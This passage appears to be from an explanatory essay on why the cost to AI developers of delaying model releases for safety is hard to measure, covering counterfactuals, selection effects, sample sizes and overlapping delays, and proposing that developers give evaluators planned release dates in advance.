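Knowing what a developer lost by delaying would require knowing what would have happened without the delay. Anthropic did very well in the years after it held back the first Claude. Its caution may have attracted customers and researchers, or the company may have succeeded despite losing an early lead. GPT-6 Astra's five-point deficit in September doesn't show that the August pause set OpenAI back, because Astra might have scored the same without the pause.

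Developers also don't choose at random when to delay. A company with a comfortable lead can wait with little risk, and if it stays in front afterwards, delay may look harmless. A company whose next model is disappointing also has little to lose by waiting, but it may then fall behind for reasons unrelated to the delay. Collecting more cases would not remove this problem unless researchers could compare developers that started in similar positions.

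Small losses are also hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the lead between developers. Suppose that lead typically shifts by two months from one generation of models to the next (a standard deviation of two months). A researcher would need about 64 comparable delays to detect an average loss of half a month with reasonable confidence, and seven or eight to detect a loss of a month and a half. Both figures apply only if the delays are comparable, and those of 2026 ranged from a partial two-week pause to a shelved model with no new release date.

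Several of the delays also overlapped. If Anthropic and OpenAI each lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, but both lose ground to Google, Meta and Chinese developers that keep going. Developers could make the effects of delay easier to measure by giving evaluators their planned training and release dates in advance. The evaluators could later compare those dates with the actual ones and check whether a delayed model was any safer when it was released.
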